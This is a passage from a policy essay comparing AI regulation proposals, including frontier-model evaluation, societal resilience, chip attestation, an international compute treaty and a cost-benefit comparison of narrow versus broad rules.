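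Sacks's argument about small models is weak against the outline, which applies only to companies at or near the frontier. It is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for evaluators and wait for permission just as it became a serious competitor. Karpf's objection partly supports Amodei's plan, since a law enforced by an agency would take the decision away from Anthropic. The exemption for small models answers Sacks's argument, but it also leaves out the downloadable models that worry safety advocates. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Any bill would also need the President's signature.

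Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. There is evidence for this approach against cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski found that AI-run campaigns so far had exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organisations can fix without knowing which model the attacker used. Resilience is also hard to enforce, because thousands of hospitals, councils and small firms would have to do the work, whereas a model restriction binds perhaps five companies. It helps less against a harm that nobody could recover from, such as an engineered pandemic.

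Gomes proposes regulating hardware and leaving open weights unrestricted. Chips would produce a signed record of the work they run, called attestation, and limit large jobs that lack one. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. It would cover foreign models as well as American ones, since both need chips. But Gomes concedes that older chips lack these features and that the scheme raises civil liberties concerns, because a chip that reports on its owner's work is a surveillance device. The scheme would also miss models small enough to run on a laptop, which Gomes describes as a growing share of the risk.

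The strictest scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would have physical access to the chips inside them.

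The hardware and training thresholds work together better for the ban than for the monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². Small unregistered sites could therefore carry out runs that require approval without getting it. A hundred of these sites working together could also reach the banned level in 18 days if slow connections between them didn't reduce their speed, though a group that large would be harder to hide.

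Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better training methods, though this would be much harder to verify than restrictions on chips. They propose interviews and whistleblowers, and admit that their plan could leak secrets, create openings for authoritarian abuse and give up the American lead. They say the political will does not yet exist. They favor a treaty over national action because, they argue, an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

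### Enforceable rules and dangerous models

The main objection to designing for enforcement is that officials will restrict what they can reach and miss what is dangerous. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier applies this objection to the June shutdown. Much of a model's hacking ability comes from its *harness*, the ordinary software that gives it tools and directs its work, and other groups had matched some of Anthropic's results by using better harnesses with cheaper models. Schneier expected open models to be less than a year behind, so banning one model would at best cause a short delay.

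That delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the flaws a new model can find. Schneier's point is also a reason to base restrictions on tests rather than computing thresholds, because an agency that tests models with good harnesses will notice when a cheap model becomes dangerous, even if it falls below the threshold.

A broad rule that nobody applies, like the AI Diffusion Rule, has the opposite problem. A rule's effect is the share of the danger it covers multiplied by the share of that danger officials stop. Suppose a narrow rule covers 30% of the danger and officials stop 80% of that, or 24% of the total. If a broad rule covers 90% but officials stop only 10% of that, they stop 9% of the total. The broad rule would do better only if officials stopped more than about 27% of what it covers. If half the people the narrow rule blocks switch to a model it does not cover, its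 effect falls to 12%, which is still more than the broad rule's 9%.

This calculation counts all risks equally, so it fails when the narrow rule leaves out the worst one. Open-weight models may become such a case, because nobody can undo their release and the White House's testing framework reportedly exempts them. An agency could test them anyway and end the exemption when one reaches the level at which the framework covers closed models.
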